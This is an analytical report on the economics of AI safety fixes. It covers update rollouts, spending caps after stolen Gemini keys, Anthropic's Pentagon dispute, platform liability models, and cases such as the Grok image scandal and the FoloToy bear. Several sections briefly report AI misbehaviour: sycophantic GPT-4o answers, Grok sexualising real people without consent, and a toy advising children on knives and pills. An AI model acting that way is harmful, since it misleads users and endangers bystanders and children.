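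Automatic updates protect third parties when a firm would never have installed the update itself. They also expose every product that receives them to the provider's mistakes at about the same time. In April 2025, OpenAI sent ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that was criticized, according to Fortune, as borderline sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. This was a general update rather than a safety fix, but a bad safety fix would spread the same way. A product pinned to a specific dated version of the model would not have received the update.

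Azure reduces this danger by updating one region after another, so Microsoft can stop if early customers report trouble. It also offers a replacement model for testing about 90 days before the old one is retired, though not necessarily in every region. When Microsoft replaced two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in March 2026, the new model had not previously been available on the regional standard service in any of the eight affected regions. Firms could test it on Azure's global service, but a firm that had promised to keep its customers' data in a single region could not use real conversations in that test.

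A provider could keep the old version available for a few weeks after an automatic update, so that a firm whose product broke could go back. But firms might return to the faulty version just to avoid retesting. Charging them for the extra weeks would discourage this, and refunding those that report a real defect in the update would give the provider a reason to be careful.

Urgent faults leave less time to test a replacement. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on short notice if it finds a security problem. Retiring the model stops the harm even when no tested replacement exists, and the downstream firm bears the cost of the interruption.

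### Copies beyond the provider's reach

A cloud service can retire an open-weight model from its own machines. AWS removed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from Bedrock in July 2026 and plans to remove the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in March 2027. But customers with the hardware can run their own copies, so retirement could move some products off a service that can still add a filter and onto private machines where only the customer can add one.

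The provider may not know whom to tell about a fix. People can download the weights without becoming customers, pass them on, and fine-tune them into new models with different names. Someone who runs one of these models would have to learn that the original had a fault, find out whether the fine-tuned copy shares it, and then repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. A small add-on such as the 50-token patch that Arif and colleagues tested would take less work to install, but it might work less well on a copy that has since changed.

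Discounts for prompt installation don't help when the original download was free. A provider can still make the corrected version more appealing by combining the fix with new abilities or better performance. Firms that would not spend $50,000 on safety alone may then install it for the other improvements. Firms that are content with the old model's performance will probably keep it.

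## Usage limits and the seller's lost revenue

A usage limit on a hosted model needs no installation. Its main drawback is that people use the model less, and the pricing plan determines which firm loses money as a result.

### Four kinds of limit

A *rate limit* caps how fast a customer can use the model. A *spending cap* stops the service when the bill reaches a set amount. A *use ban* forbids certain purposes, such as forging documents. *Approved access* restricts a model or feature to people the provider has checked.

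| Limit | Harm | Computing capacity | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows a fraudster who needs thousands of messages, but not one who needs a single answer | Reduces peaks in demand | Cuts token sales, or pushes customers to a dearer plan |
| Spending cap | Limits losses from a stolen key or a program stuck in a loop | Saves capacity only when customers reach the cap | Cuts token sales, but may attract cautious customers |
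| Use ban | Works if the provider can detect the use or the customer obeys | Usually saves little | Loses buyers who want the banned use |
| Approved access | Keeps a dangerous ability from most people | Saves a lot while few people have access | Gives up most sales, at least at first |

How a customer can get a usage limit lifted suggests why the seller imposed it. If anyone can remove the limit by paying more, it probably protects capacity or revenue, since fraudsters can pay too. If customers have to prove who they are and what they want the model for, the seller is more likely trying to prevent harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way, although the restriction also limited demand for an expensive model. Requiring payment can also deter abuse because it makes users easier to identify, so when xAI limited image generation by its model Grok to paying subscribers, the restriction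 could both discourage abuse and sell subscriptions.

### Who gains from a cap

Suppose a cap reduces use of the travel chatbot by 40 million tokens a month. The tokens sell for $10 per million and cost the provider $4 per million to serve.

| Firm | Income lost | Cost saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider paid by the token | $400 | $160 | Loses $240 |
| Provider paid a flat fee | $0 | $160 | Gains $160 |
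| Downstream firm that buys tokens and charges its users a flat fee | $0 | $400 | Gains $400 |

The same cap is bad for a provider that sells tokens and good for a downstream firm that buys them, whether or not it makes anyone safer. If the lost messages were worth $300 to travellers and cost $160 to serve, the cap is worth having only if it prevents more than $140 of harm, such as fraud. However much harm it prevented, the downstream firm would gain $400 and the provider, which is paid by the token, would lose $240.

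These figures assume that no customer leaves. If the cap drives away one subscriber who pays $200 a month, the flat-fee provider's $160 gain becomes a $40 loss, less whatever it saves by no longer serving that subscriber.

They also assume that the freed capacity goes unused. If other customers are waiting, the provider can sell them the 40 million tokens for $400. A provider paid by the token then loses nothing from the cap. A flat-fee provider gains $400 rather than $160, because it now sells capacity that its heaviest users were getting at no extra charge. A shortage of computing power can therefore make a provider favour limits it would otherwise resist.

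### Stolen keys and spending caps

An *access key* is a secret string of characters that the provider uses to identify which account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account holder's expense. If a thief uses 40 million tokens at the prices above and the account holder has to pay, the provider makes $240 from the theft. If the provider cancels the bill, it loses the $160 it spent on computing. So who has to pay the bill affects how hard the provider will try to stop the thief.

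In February 2026, somebody used a key belonging to a three-person firm in Mexico to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models in about two days, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. The firm normally spent about $180 a month. The developers said in Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) that Google had not reduced the bill by 5 March. If running Gemini cost Google 40 per cent of the price, as in the invented example, Google would make about $49,000 if the firm paid in full and lose about $33,000 if it paid nothing.

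Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that one of the developers said Google should offer spending caps and freeze an account when its use jumps. A cap at ten times the firm's normal bill, enforced immediately, would have limited the charges to $1,800. Some Reddit users also blamed Google for changing its rules on whether developers needed to keep API keys secret.

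Google introduced monthly spending caps for Gemini projects on 16 March. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) notes that developers had gone without hard limits for years, although competitors such as OpenAI had already dealt with the problem. Seven months earlier, a billing fault had left some developers with bills of more than $70,000 for services they had never used.

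Here the customers asked for the limit and carried the risk until Google introduced it. The delay fits the incentives of a seller paid by the token, but it is weak evidence of Google's motives, since measuring use quickly across a large cloud service is also technically hard. The delay also cost Google business. In the forum thread *How to limit my budget cost say $30 a month*, one customer wrote that they had stopped using Google's service because it had no hard cap.

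A cap also depends on how quickly the provider measures use. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, another thread on Google's forum, a customer reported charges on a key meant for web browsers. The customer had set an alert at €80, but it arrived a few hours late. Charges had reached about €28,000 by the time the customer reacted, and the final bill was more than €54,000. At the average rate of roughly €4,150 an hour, a cap that acted ten minutes late would have let through about €700.

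A Google employee replied that the company had begun requiring new US customers to pay in advance. A thief can then spend only the prepaid balance, unless the account refills automatically. Prepayment also gives Google the customer's money earlier and, as with other purchased credits, can make it harder for a dissatisfied customer to leave.

A bill may exceed even a cap that the customer has set. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer reports setting a monthly limit of €600 and still running up €1,006.55 by the end of May 2026. This account has not been independently confirmed.

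The contract could make the customer pay charges up to the cap and the provider bear anything above it. If the May account is correct, the customer would have paid €600 and Google would have given up the other €406.55. The customer would still have a reason to protect the key, and the provider to enforce the cap quickly. US law similarly limits a cardholder's liability for a stolen credit card to $50. None of these cases shows how OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon would divide the charges from a stolen key.

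A hard cap can also harm honest customers. If the travel chatbot reaches its cap during an airline strike, it will stop working when travellers need it most. A thief could deliberately use up the allowance to shut the chatbot down. The application firm might prefer a low cap on each key and a higher one on the whole account, so that one stolen key could not use up the whole account's allowance.

### Limits on flat-fee subscriptions

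A provider that charges a flat fee has its own reasons to limit heavy users. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its paid Claude subscriptions, which took effect on 28 August. It said that some subscribers were running its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access against its rules. One user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

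If that user's tokens had a list price of $20,000 and serving them cost 40 per cent of that, Anthropic would have spent $8,000, equal to the monthly fees of 40 such subscribers. Anthropic asked for this limit, and the heaviest users bore most of its cost. Subscribers on the most expensive plans could buy more use at the normal token price, which suggests that the limits were mainly about capacity and revenue. They may still have had a small safety benefit, because a provider that stops people from reselling access knows more about who is using its model.

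A year later, Anthropic planned a stricter limit for Claude Fable 5. From 8 July 2026, a week after the model's return, subscribers would have to buy credits at the normal token price to use it, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). An Anthropic engineer said the company planned to restore the model to standard plans when "capacity allows", but gave no date. After complaints online, Anthropic extended subscribers' access until 12 July.

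Anthropic chose to impose the limit, and subscribers would bear the cost. The reason may well have been a shortage of capacity, since every token a subscriber used took computing power that Anthropic could have sold to someone else. But the change would also let Anthropic earn separate income from Fable 5 instead of covering its cost from subscriptions. A limit that applied only at busy times would have been better evidence that capacity was the sole concern. Safety is an unlikely explanation, because subscribers could regain access by paying extra.

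### Anthropic's ban on two military uses

A use ban can cost the seller a customer, and it is hard to enforce when other firms stand between the seller and the user. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, involved both problems. The department began using special government versions of Claude in March 2025 through Anthropic's partner platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence contractors also built Claude into products and services they sold to the government.

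The partner platforms accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. This policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans because it could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the government models recorded. The bans depended on the department and the intermediary firms following the contract.

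In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and offered to help with a move to another supplier.

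The department objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. In November 2026, he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that a supplier was a risk to the department's supply chain if weapons makers could not use its product for their work. The restrictions he listed are broader than the two bans still in dispute in the court's account of the negotiations.

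Neither ban obviously saved Anthropic capacity, and both put revenue at risk. Its agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company later told the court that the government's full response could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A firm that cared only about immediate sales would probably have dropped the bans, although a reputation for keeping its limits might attract other customers.

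The lost revenue does not show that the bans prevented harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If the department can get the same work from a rival's model, Anthropic loses the sale and the use it wanted to prevent may go ahead anyway.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let his department exclude suppliers from certain purchases. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to the work contractors do for the department.

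Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found Anthropic did not fit the definition. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly reach into models it had already delivered. The court also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

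The second designation rested on a more broadly worded law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could use the majority's reading of the law against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

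ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the narrower law. Their ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny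 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The second designation remained in force in the meantime.

The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect safety updates as well as use bans. The National Law Review article argues that a developer's ability to update its software could now make the developer a supply chain risk, because an update might change what the product does. This is the article's inference, not a court ruling on updates. If the article is right, a provider that can repair its model after release may find it harder to sell to the government than one that cannot.

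Anthropic already had little control over the government versions of Claude after delivery. The California court found that the company could not alter or shut down a deployed model. To change one, Anthropic had to train a replacement, and any safety update had to wait until the department and the cloud providers had tested the replacement.

### The cost to contractors

Contractors had to respond to a dispute over terms they had not set. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer their products to keep their defence contracts. Outside defence, one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

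Suppose a contractor makes $5 million a year from defence work and spends $200,000 a year on Claude. Replacing Claude and retesting the product would cost $600,000. The contractor will switch, because keeping Claude would put the $5 million at risk. Anthropic loses $200,000 a year, and the contractor pays the $600,000 even if it never wanted to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The ban's unclear scope adds to Anthropic's lost revenue. The rule prohibits a contractor from using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract", but National Law Review finds it unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that supports the work indirectly, or Claude inside another company's software. Contractors have also received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. A contractor that cannot trace every model in its software may remove Claude from its whole business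 rather than risk a false certificate.

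## Platforms that enforce safety on others

An app store or cloud marketplace can make thousands of firms adopt the same safety fix by refusing to carry products without it. But the platform takes a commission on those products, so a rule that reduces sales also reduces its income.

### Why platforms make rules

In a *two-sided market*, a platform serves two groups that need each other, such as the developers and users of apps. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Rochet and Tirole (2003) argued that such a platform must attract both groups, and modelled how it divides its charges between them. Charging developers a dollar has a different effect from charging users a dollar, because the size of each group affects how much the other will pay to join.

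Safety rules also affect both users and developers. Suppose a store has 1,000 users and 100 apps, and its income depends on the 100,000 possible matches between them. It then requires every developer to install a filter, and ten developers leave rather than pay for one. If the safer store attracts 200 more users, the number of possible matches rises to 108,000 and the store earns more. No developer would have installed the filter on its own, because one safer app in a hundred would not have attracted those users. Users cannot install the filter themselves.

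If users do not notice the improvement, matches fall to 90,000 and the store loses a tenth of its income. It would need about 11 per cent more users to make up the loss. A platform acting in its own interest therefore can't be relied on to address faults that harm people who don't use it.

Kevin Boudreau and Andrei Hagiu compared platforms to public regulators in "Platform Rules" (2009). They argued that besides setting prices, a platform decides who may join, writes the contracts, designs the technology and controls what each side learns about the other. Their examples ranged from Facebook to a property development in Tokyo. Unlike a public regulator, a platform normally makes its rules for profit.

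### When a platform keeps an app it should remove

Suppose an app is worth 40 in total to its users, its developer and the platform, but does 50 of harm to outsiders. The platform should remove it, because the app leaves people 10 worse off overall. But the platform earns 15 of the 40 in commission and bears only 10 of the harm, through complaints and damage to its reputation. It gains 5 by keeping the app, so it doesn't remove it.

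The platform now bears 20 per cent of the harm. If its share rose above 30 per cent, it would remove the app, because its cost would exceed its commission of 15. But if the platform bore all the harm, it would also remove some apps that are worth keeping. For example, a second app that is also worth 40 but causes only 20 in harm is worth keeping, but a fully liable platform would remove it because it would pay 20 to earn 15.

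| Harm to outsiders | Net value of the app | Platform bears 20% | Platform bears 37.5% | Platform bears 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | Gains 5, keeps it | Loses 3.75, removes it | Loses 35, removes it |
| 20 | 20 | Gains 11, keeps it | Gains 7.5, keeps it | Loses 5, removes it |

The platform makes the right choice in both cases when it bears 37.5 per cent of the harm, because that is its share of the app's value (15 out of 40). But a law could hardly set a separate percentage for every app, and courts rarely know what an app is worth.

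A fully liable platform could also keep the second app by charging a higher commission. If the commission rose from 15 to 22, the platform would gain 2, and the developer and users would still have 18 between them. Platforms are therefore most likely to remove too many apps when they charge every developer the same percentage, or when a small developer cannot afford the higher fee.

### When the developer cannot pay for the harm

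*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses a platform that hosts both safe and harmful firms and cannot tell them apart without checking. The platform can raise its price, which may drive the harmful firms away, or spend money to find and block them. Which method works depends on how much compensation the firms themselves can pay.

The following numbers are invented, but the results come from Hua and Spier's formulas. A harmful app gains 40 from each contact with a user and has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. A safe app gains 30 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing the same harm. One app in five is harmful.

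If developers have no money to pay victims, the platform charges 30, the most that developers of safe apps will pay. A higher price would drive those developers away first, so only checks can remove the harmful apps. If the platform isn't liable, it earns 30 from each harmful app and has no reason to look for such apps.

If the platform has to pay the full 100 whenever harm occurs, each harmful app costs it an expected 50 and brings in 30, a loss of 20. But the total loss to society is only 10, because the app's developer gains 10, which the platform ignores. The platform therefore spends too much on checks. Liability of 80 reduces its expected loss to 10, the same as society's, and so gives it the right incentive.

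Price becomes more useful when developers can pay part of the compensation, because harmful apps then expect to pay more than safe ones.

| Developer pays, per 100 of harm | Platform's choice without liability | Platform liability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Charges 30 and does not check | 80 | Price stays at 30; platform checks apps |
| 30 | Charges 25 and admits everyone | At least 34 | Price rises to 27; harmful apps leave |
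| 50 | Charges 25; harmful apps stay away | None | No change |

In the middle row, safe developers pay 2 more per contact so that the platform gives up its income from harmful developers. A higher fee after a change in the law can therefore be a sign that liability is working, although it still costs safe developers money.

Checks may also block safe apps by mistake. Hua and Spier find that this is a reason for more liability, because the platform loses a commission every time it blocks a safe app and is therefore less willing to check at all.

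The case for holding a platform liable is weaker when users can see how carefully it checks products and take all the harm into account before they buy. Unsafe products then sell for less, which reduces the platform's income even without a lawsuit. The case is stronger when the victims are bystanders, or when the users are children who do not understand the risk.

Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more doubtful about platform liability. In his model, it can reduce sellers' own investment in safety. Consumers are more likely to gain from liability when the platform faces competition, and less likely when sellers cannot pay compensation. However, if the platform can screen out sellers who cannot pay, liability encourages it to do so and the benefits grow. The case for liability is therefore clearest in both papers when a platform can do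 useful screening.

### Effects on fees and new products

Screening also changes competition among the remaining firms. In *Platform Liability and Innovation*, Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021) study a marketplace where innovators launch new products and imitators sell cheaper versions, some of which infringe the innovators' rights. The platform avoids liability if it screens sellers to a required standard and removes every infringer it finds.

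Removing imitators raises an innovator's profit on each buyer but may reduce the number of buyers, because there are fewer cheap products to choose from. Suppose an innovator made $10 from each of 1,000 buyers before the rule and makes $12 from each buyer afterwards. If 900 buyers remain, its profit rises from $10,000 to $10,800, and it has more reason to develop new products. If only 800 remain, its profit falls to $9,600. If the rule reduces innovation, everyone in the model loses, including the imitators, who have fewer products to copy.

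The platform's commission falls if screening makes sales more sensitive to the commission and rises if screening makes them less sensitive. Under strict liability, the platform must compensate innovators no matter how carefully it screens. This gives it another reason to raise the commission, because the compensation covers an innovator's lost profit after commission, and a higher commission reduces that amount.

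This last effect would not apply to a victim of an AI product, because the victim's losses do not depend on the developer's commission. Jeon and colleagues also assume that imitations do not hurt buyers and that the platform never removes a legitimate product. A store that screens AI apps for safety may protect its buyers and so attract more of them, but it may also remove harmless apps. The model therefore shows that stricter screening can reduce innovation, but it cannot be used to predict what would happen in an AI marketplace.

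### Grok and the app stores

In January 2026, Apple and Google had to decide whether to keep distributing an app that harmed bystanders. Users of the social network X were asking xAI's model Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI owned X, so it controlled both the model and the place where most people saw the results. Apple and Google distributed the X and Grok apps.

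xAI first restricted who could use the feature. On 9 January, it limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered free image tools. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes found that it still produced sexualised images of real people, sometimes after they had told it that the subject did not consent.

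Three US senators had asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their stores until xAI fixed the problem, but both apps stayed. The stores may still have acted, because a store can put pressure on a developer in private, for example by holding up an app's next version. Later that month, after a research group listed dozens of other apps that could undress people in photographs, Apple removed more than two dozen of them and Google suspended several.

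Public authorities used several kinds of pressure:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access after receiving assurances about safeguards.
- Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. It can impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a court to make payment or internet companies withdraw their services.
- California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.
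- The European Commission told X to keep its documents about Grok, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

After the first measure, xAI had to make a change immediately if it wanted to keep its users in those countries, but the two investigations did not by themselves require a fix.

The stores had a financial interest in the outcome. Apple's standard commission on subscriptions was 30 per cent in the first year and 15 per cent after that, while Google charged 15 per cent. On a $30 monthly Grok subscription bought through an app, Apple would receive $9 a month in the first year and Google $4.50. xAI's first restriction could therefore have increased the stores' income from Grok, while removing the apps would have ended that income.

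There is no evidence that this decided the matter. Even 100,000 such subscriptions would bring Apple only $900,000 a month, a tiny amount for a company whose services earn more than $100 billion a year. Apple may also have been cautious because X is a large social network with many ordinary uses, and because xAI was already suing Apple over its treatment of Grok in the App Store. The public record does not show how much weight Apple or Google gave to any of these reasons.

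In Hua and Spier's terms, the people in the photographs were bystanders, which strengthens the case for making a platform liable. But xAI was a large company, and under their model there is no reason to hold the stores liable if the developer can pay and the courts make it pay. The case for holding stores liable is stronger for the small undressing apps, whose makers may have little money or be hard to find.

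### FoloToy's teddy bear

A model provider can also act as a private regulator by cutting off a customer that breaks its rules. FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear discussed sexual fetishes and told testers where to find knives, pills and matches.

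OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which forbid using its models to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and was carrying out an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

*Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*, from Fox News, reports that FoloToy resumed sales of Kumma a week after suspending them. FoloToy described its audit as a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". It said it had strengthened its filters and added safety rules through its cloud system, so owners had nothing to install.

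Accounts differ on which model the bear used when it returned. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, FoloToy's website said Kumma now ran on a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform. But in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models that owners could choose in FoloToy's web portal. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access.

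FoloToy checked its own repair before the toy went back on sale, and no source reports that OpenAI or an independent laboratory tested it first. PIRG later did some testing and reported in December that Kumma no longer gave the earlier answers about matches and kink, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is better evidence than the company's own statement, but it does not show how the bear would handle other topics or behave after the next change of model.

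PIRG found the fault and checked the repair, and neither FoloToy nor OpenAI is reported to have paid it for this work. FoloToy bore the cost of its audit and lost about a week of sales. It kept its price at $99, so new buyers did not pay a visible surcharge. OpenAI gave up FoloToy's token fees during the suspension. None of these costs is public, so it is impossible to say who bore the largest.

In January, Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026) called on toy makers to publish their answers to questions from the US Senate. A letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2026) shows that senators were still seeking clarification from FoloToy on 11 February, eight weeks after their first questions. If FoloToy had published its test results when Kumma returned, parents and other providers could have judged the repair for themselves.

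### When a firm can change providers

A provider's threat to cut off a customer is weaker when the customer can easily replace the provider. Suppose a toy maker would lose $200,000 a year without an AI model, and its provider demands a repair that costs $50,000. If no other model would work, the toy maker will pay for the repair. If it can switch for $5,000 to a second provider that doesn't require the repair, it will switch.

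Switching models probably cost FoloToy little, because its portal already offered several. But a different model was not necessarily safer. Landymore notes that in PIRG's original tests, the bear gave its advice on knives and matches when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral rather than on GPT-4o.

Developers can also get access to a new provider quickly. In a March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG described signing up as a developer with several companies. According to Futurism, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", while Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Even Anthropic's question would not necessarily stop a toy maker willing to answer dishonestly.

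Competition between platforms also weakens compliance in other industries. Madhulika Kaul's research on companies such as Airbnb and Uber found that competing platforms encourage firms to get around the rules, according to HEC Paris' *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules*.

A shared standard can restore the threat. If the second provider demands the same $50,000 repair, moving will cost the toy maker $55,000, so staying and making the repair is cheaper. But each provider has a reason to abandon the standard. Suppose five providers each serve 20 toy makers and earn $3,000 a year from each one. A provider that drops the requirement could attract the other 80 toy makers and earn another $240,000 a year. The standard will hold only if abandoning it costs a provider more than that, through fines, liability or lost reputation.

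Even a standard that every model provider follows does not cover a toy maker that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A shop or app store can cover this case by testing the finished product, whichever model it uses. A toy maker that didn't pass would have to find another way to reach its customers. FoloToy already sold Kumma through its own website, so only a rule that covered direct sales would have applied to it.

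Providers also need to recognise a firm that another provider has suspended. They could share a list of suspended firms, but one provider's mistake could then shut a firm out of the whole market. Some providers also compete with their customers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that the law should stop providers from using unjust differences in price, speed or quality to hold back rival applications. A shared list would give such a provider a more powerful way to hold back its rivals.

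A safer approach would be for providers to agree on a test and readmit any firm that passes it. If each of five providers demanded its own $10,000 test, a toy maker that wanted to offer all five models would pay $50,000. If they all accepted the same independent result, it would pay $10,000, or the providers could split that at $2,000 each. The tester would need to be free to fail a product without losing its next contract, which is easier if the toy maker does not choose the tester.

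## Contracts that leave the cost of fixes open

Even if every provider accepted the same safety test, a toy maker and its provider would still have to settle who pays for the fix when a toy fails, and their contract may not cover this.

A contract may not specify who pays for a fix. The travel application firm's agreement, for example, does not address forged confirmations. Better drafting could prevent this, at least for foreseeable faults.

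Other disputes arise because the facts are unclear, even when the contract is clear. If the firm that caused a fault must pay for the repair, the firms have to establish whether the forgeries came from the model or from the application firm's instructions. They need either evidence of the cause or a way to divide the cost without it.

Sometimes the contract assigns fixes to a firm that can't make them. An application firm may have promised to correct any fault in its chatbot, but it can't retrain a model whose weights belong to someone else. It may also be unable to pay the provider to retrain the model, for example if the provider charges $100,000 and the firm has only $20,000.

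### The hold-up problem

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in "The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" (1986) that when a contract does not cover a situation, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. They called this power the *residual rights of control*. A provider that owns a model can therefore change the interface or raise the price unless it has promised not to, and customers know this when they decide how much to spend on their own products.

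Suppose a downstream firm could spend 60 to connect its fraud checks to one provider's model. The integration would be worth 100, but only with that provider, and the contract does not fix the future price of access. Once the firm has spent the 60, the provider can demand more money to maintain the interface that the integration needs. If they split the 100 equally, the firm receives 50 and loses 10 overall. The firm foresees this and does not invest, so the two firms miss out on a joint gain of 40.

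Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. The 60 has no effect on the later bargaining because the firm cannot get it back. A friendly assurance from the provider does not help much, since the provider will have the same reason to bargain hard once the firm has spent the money.

The problem shrinks if the integration also works elsewhere. If it were worth 20 with a rival provider, the firm would never accept less than 20, and the two would bargain over the other 80. The firm would then receive 60 and just cover its cost.

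### Agreeing on costs or on the right to decide

The firms could prevent hold-up by sharing the integration cost of 60 in advance. The downstream firm profits from the integration if the provider contributes more than 10, and the provider also gains as long as it contributes less than 50.

The contract could instead give the downstream firm certain decision rights, such as the right to keep the current version and interface at today's price. The provider could then no longer threaten to take away the integration's value. But a right that is too broad can discourage the provider from doing its own work to improve the integration. Suppose the provider could spend 5 to adjust its filter to the integration, adding another 12 to its value.

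| Agreement before the work starts | Downstream firm's profit | Provider's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider pays 30 of the 60 | 26 | 21 | 47 |
| Downstream firm may keep the current version at today's price | 46 | 1 | 47 |
| Downstream firm may have every later version at today's price | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the last row, the provider does not build the better filter because it would earn nothing from it. In the row above, the provider can still charge for the improvement. It would probably want a payment for granting even this narrower right, and a payment of 20 would leave both firms as well off as if they had shared the cost.

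Cost sharing requires the provider to check what the firm spent, because a firm that spent 40 could claim 60. Giving the firm a right to keep the current version avoids this audit but leaves that version's faults in use. The contract could make an exception to that right for urgent safety updates. But if the provider alone decides what counts as urgent, it can use the exception to reopen bargaining over price.

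Grossman and Hart's example was insurance, where either the company or the agent may own the client list. They argued that agents tend to own the list when renewals depend heavily on the agent's effort. By the same reasoning, the downstream firm should control version changes when its integration work matters more than the provider's repairs, and the provider should control them when the reverse is true.

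Hart and John Moore extended the argument to many people and assets in "Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" (1990). They argued that ownership gives power because an owner can exclude others from using an asset. They concluded that assets that are useless apart should have one owner. They also found that no more than one party should hold a veto over an asset, because each party with a veto can demand a share of the gain from someone else's investment. Releasing a model's weights removes much of the provider's power to exclude. A downstream firm with its own copy can spend the 60 without fear of losing access, though it has to run the model and install repairs itself.

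Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole questioned the theory's foundations in "Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts" (1999). They argued that firms need not describe future events in advance if they can predict what those events might be worth to them, because they can agree on a procedure for reporting and pricing whatever happens. Hart and Moore replied the same year that such procedures can fail if the parties are free to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole's objection is also weaker for unknown faults in AI models, since a firm that cannot imagine a fault will struggle to estimate the damage.

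### Coase's conditions for a bargain

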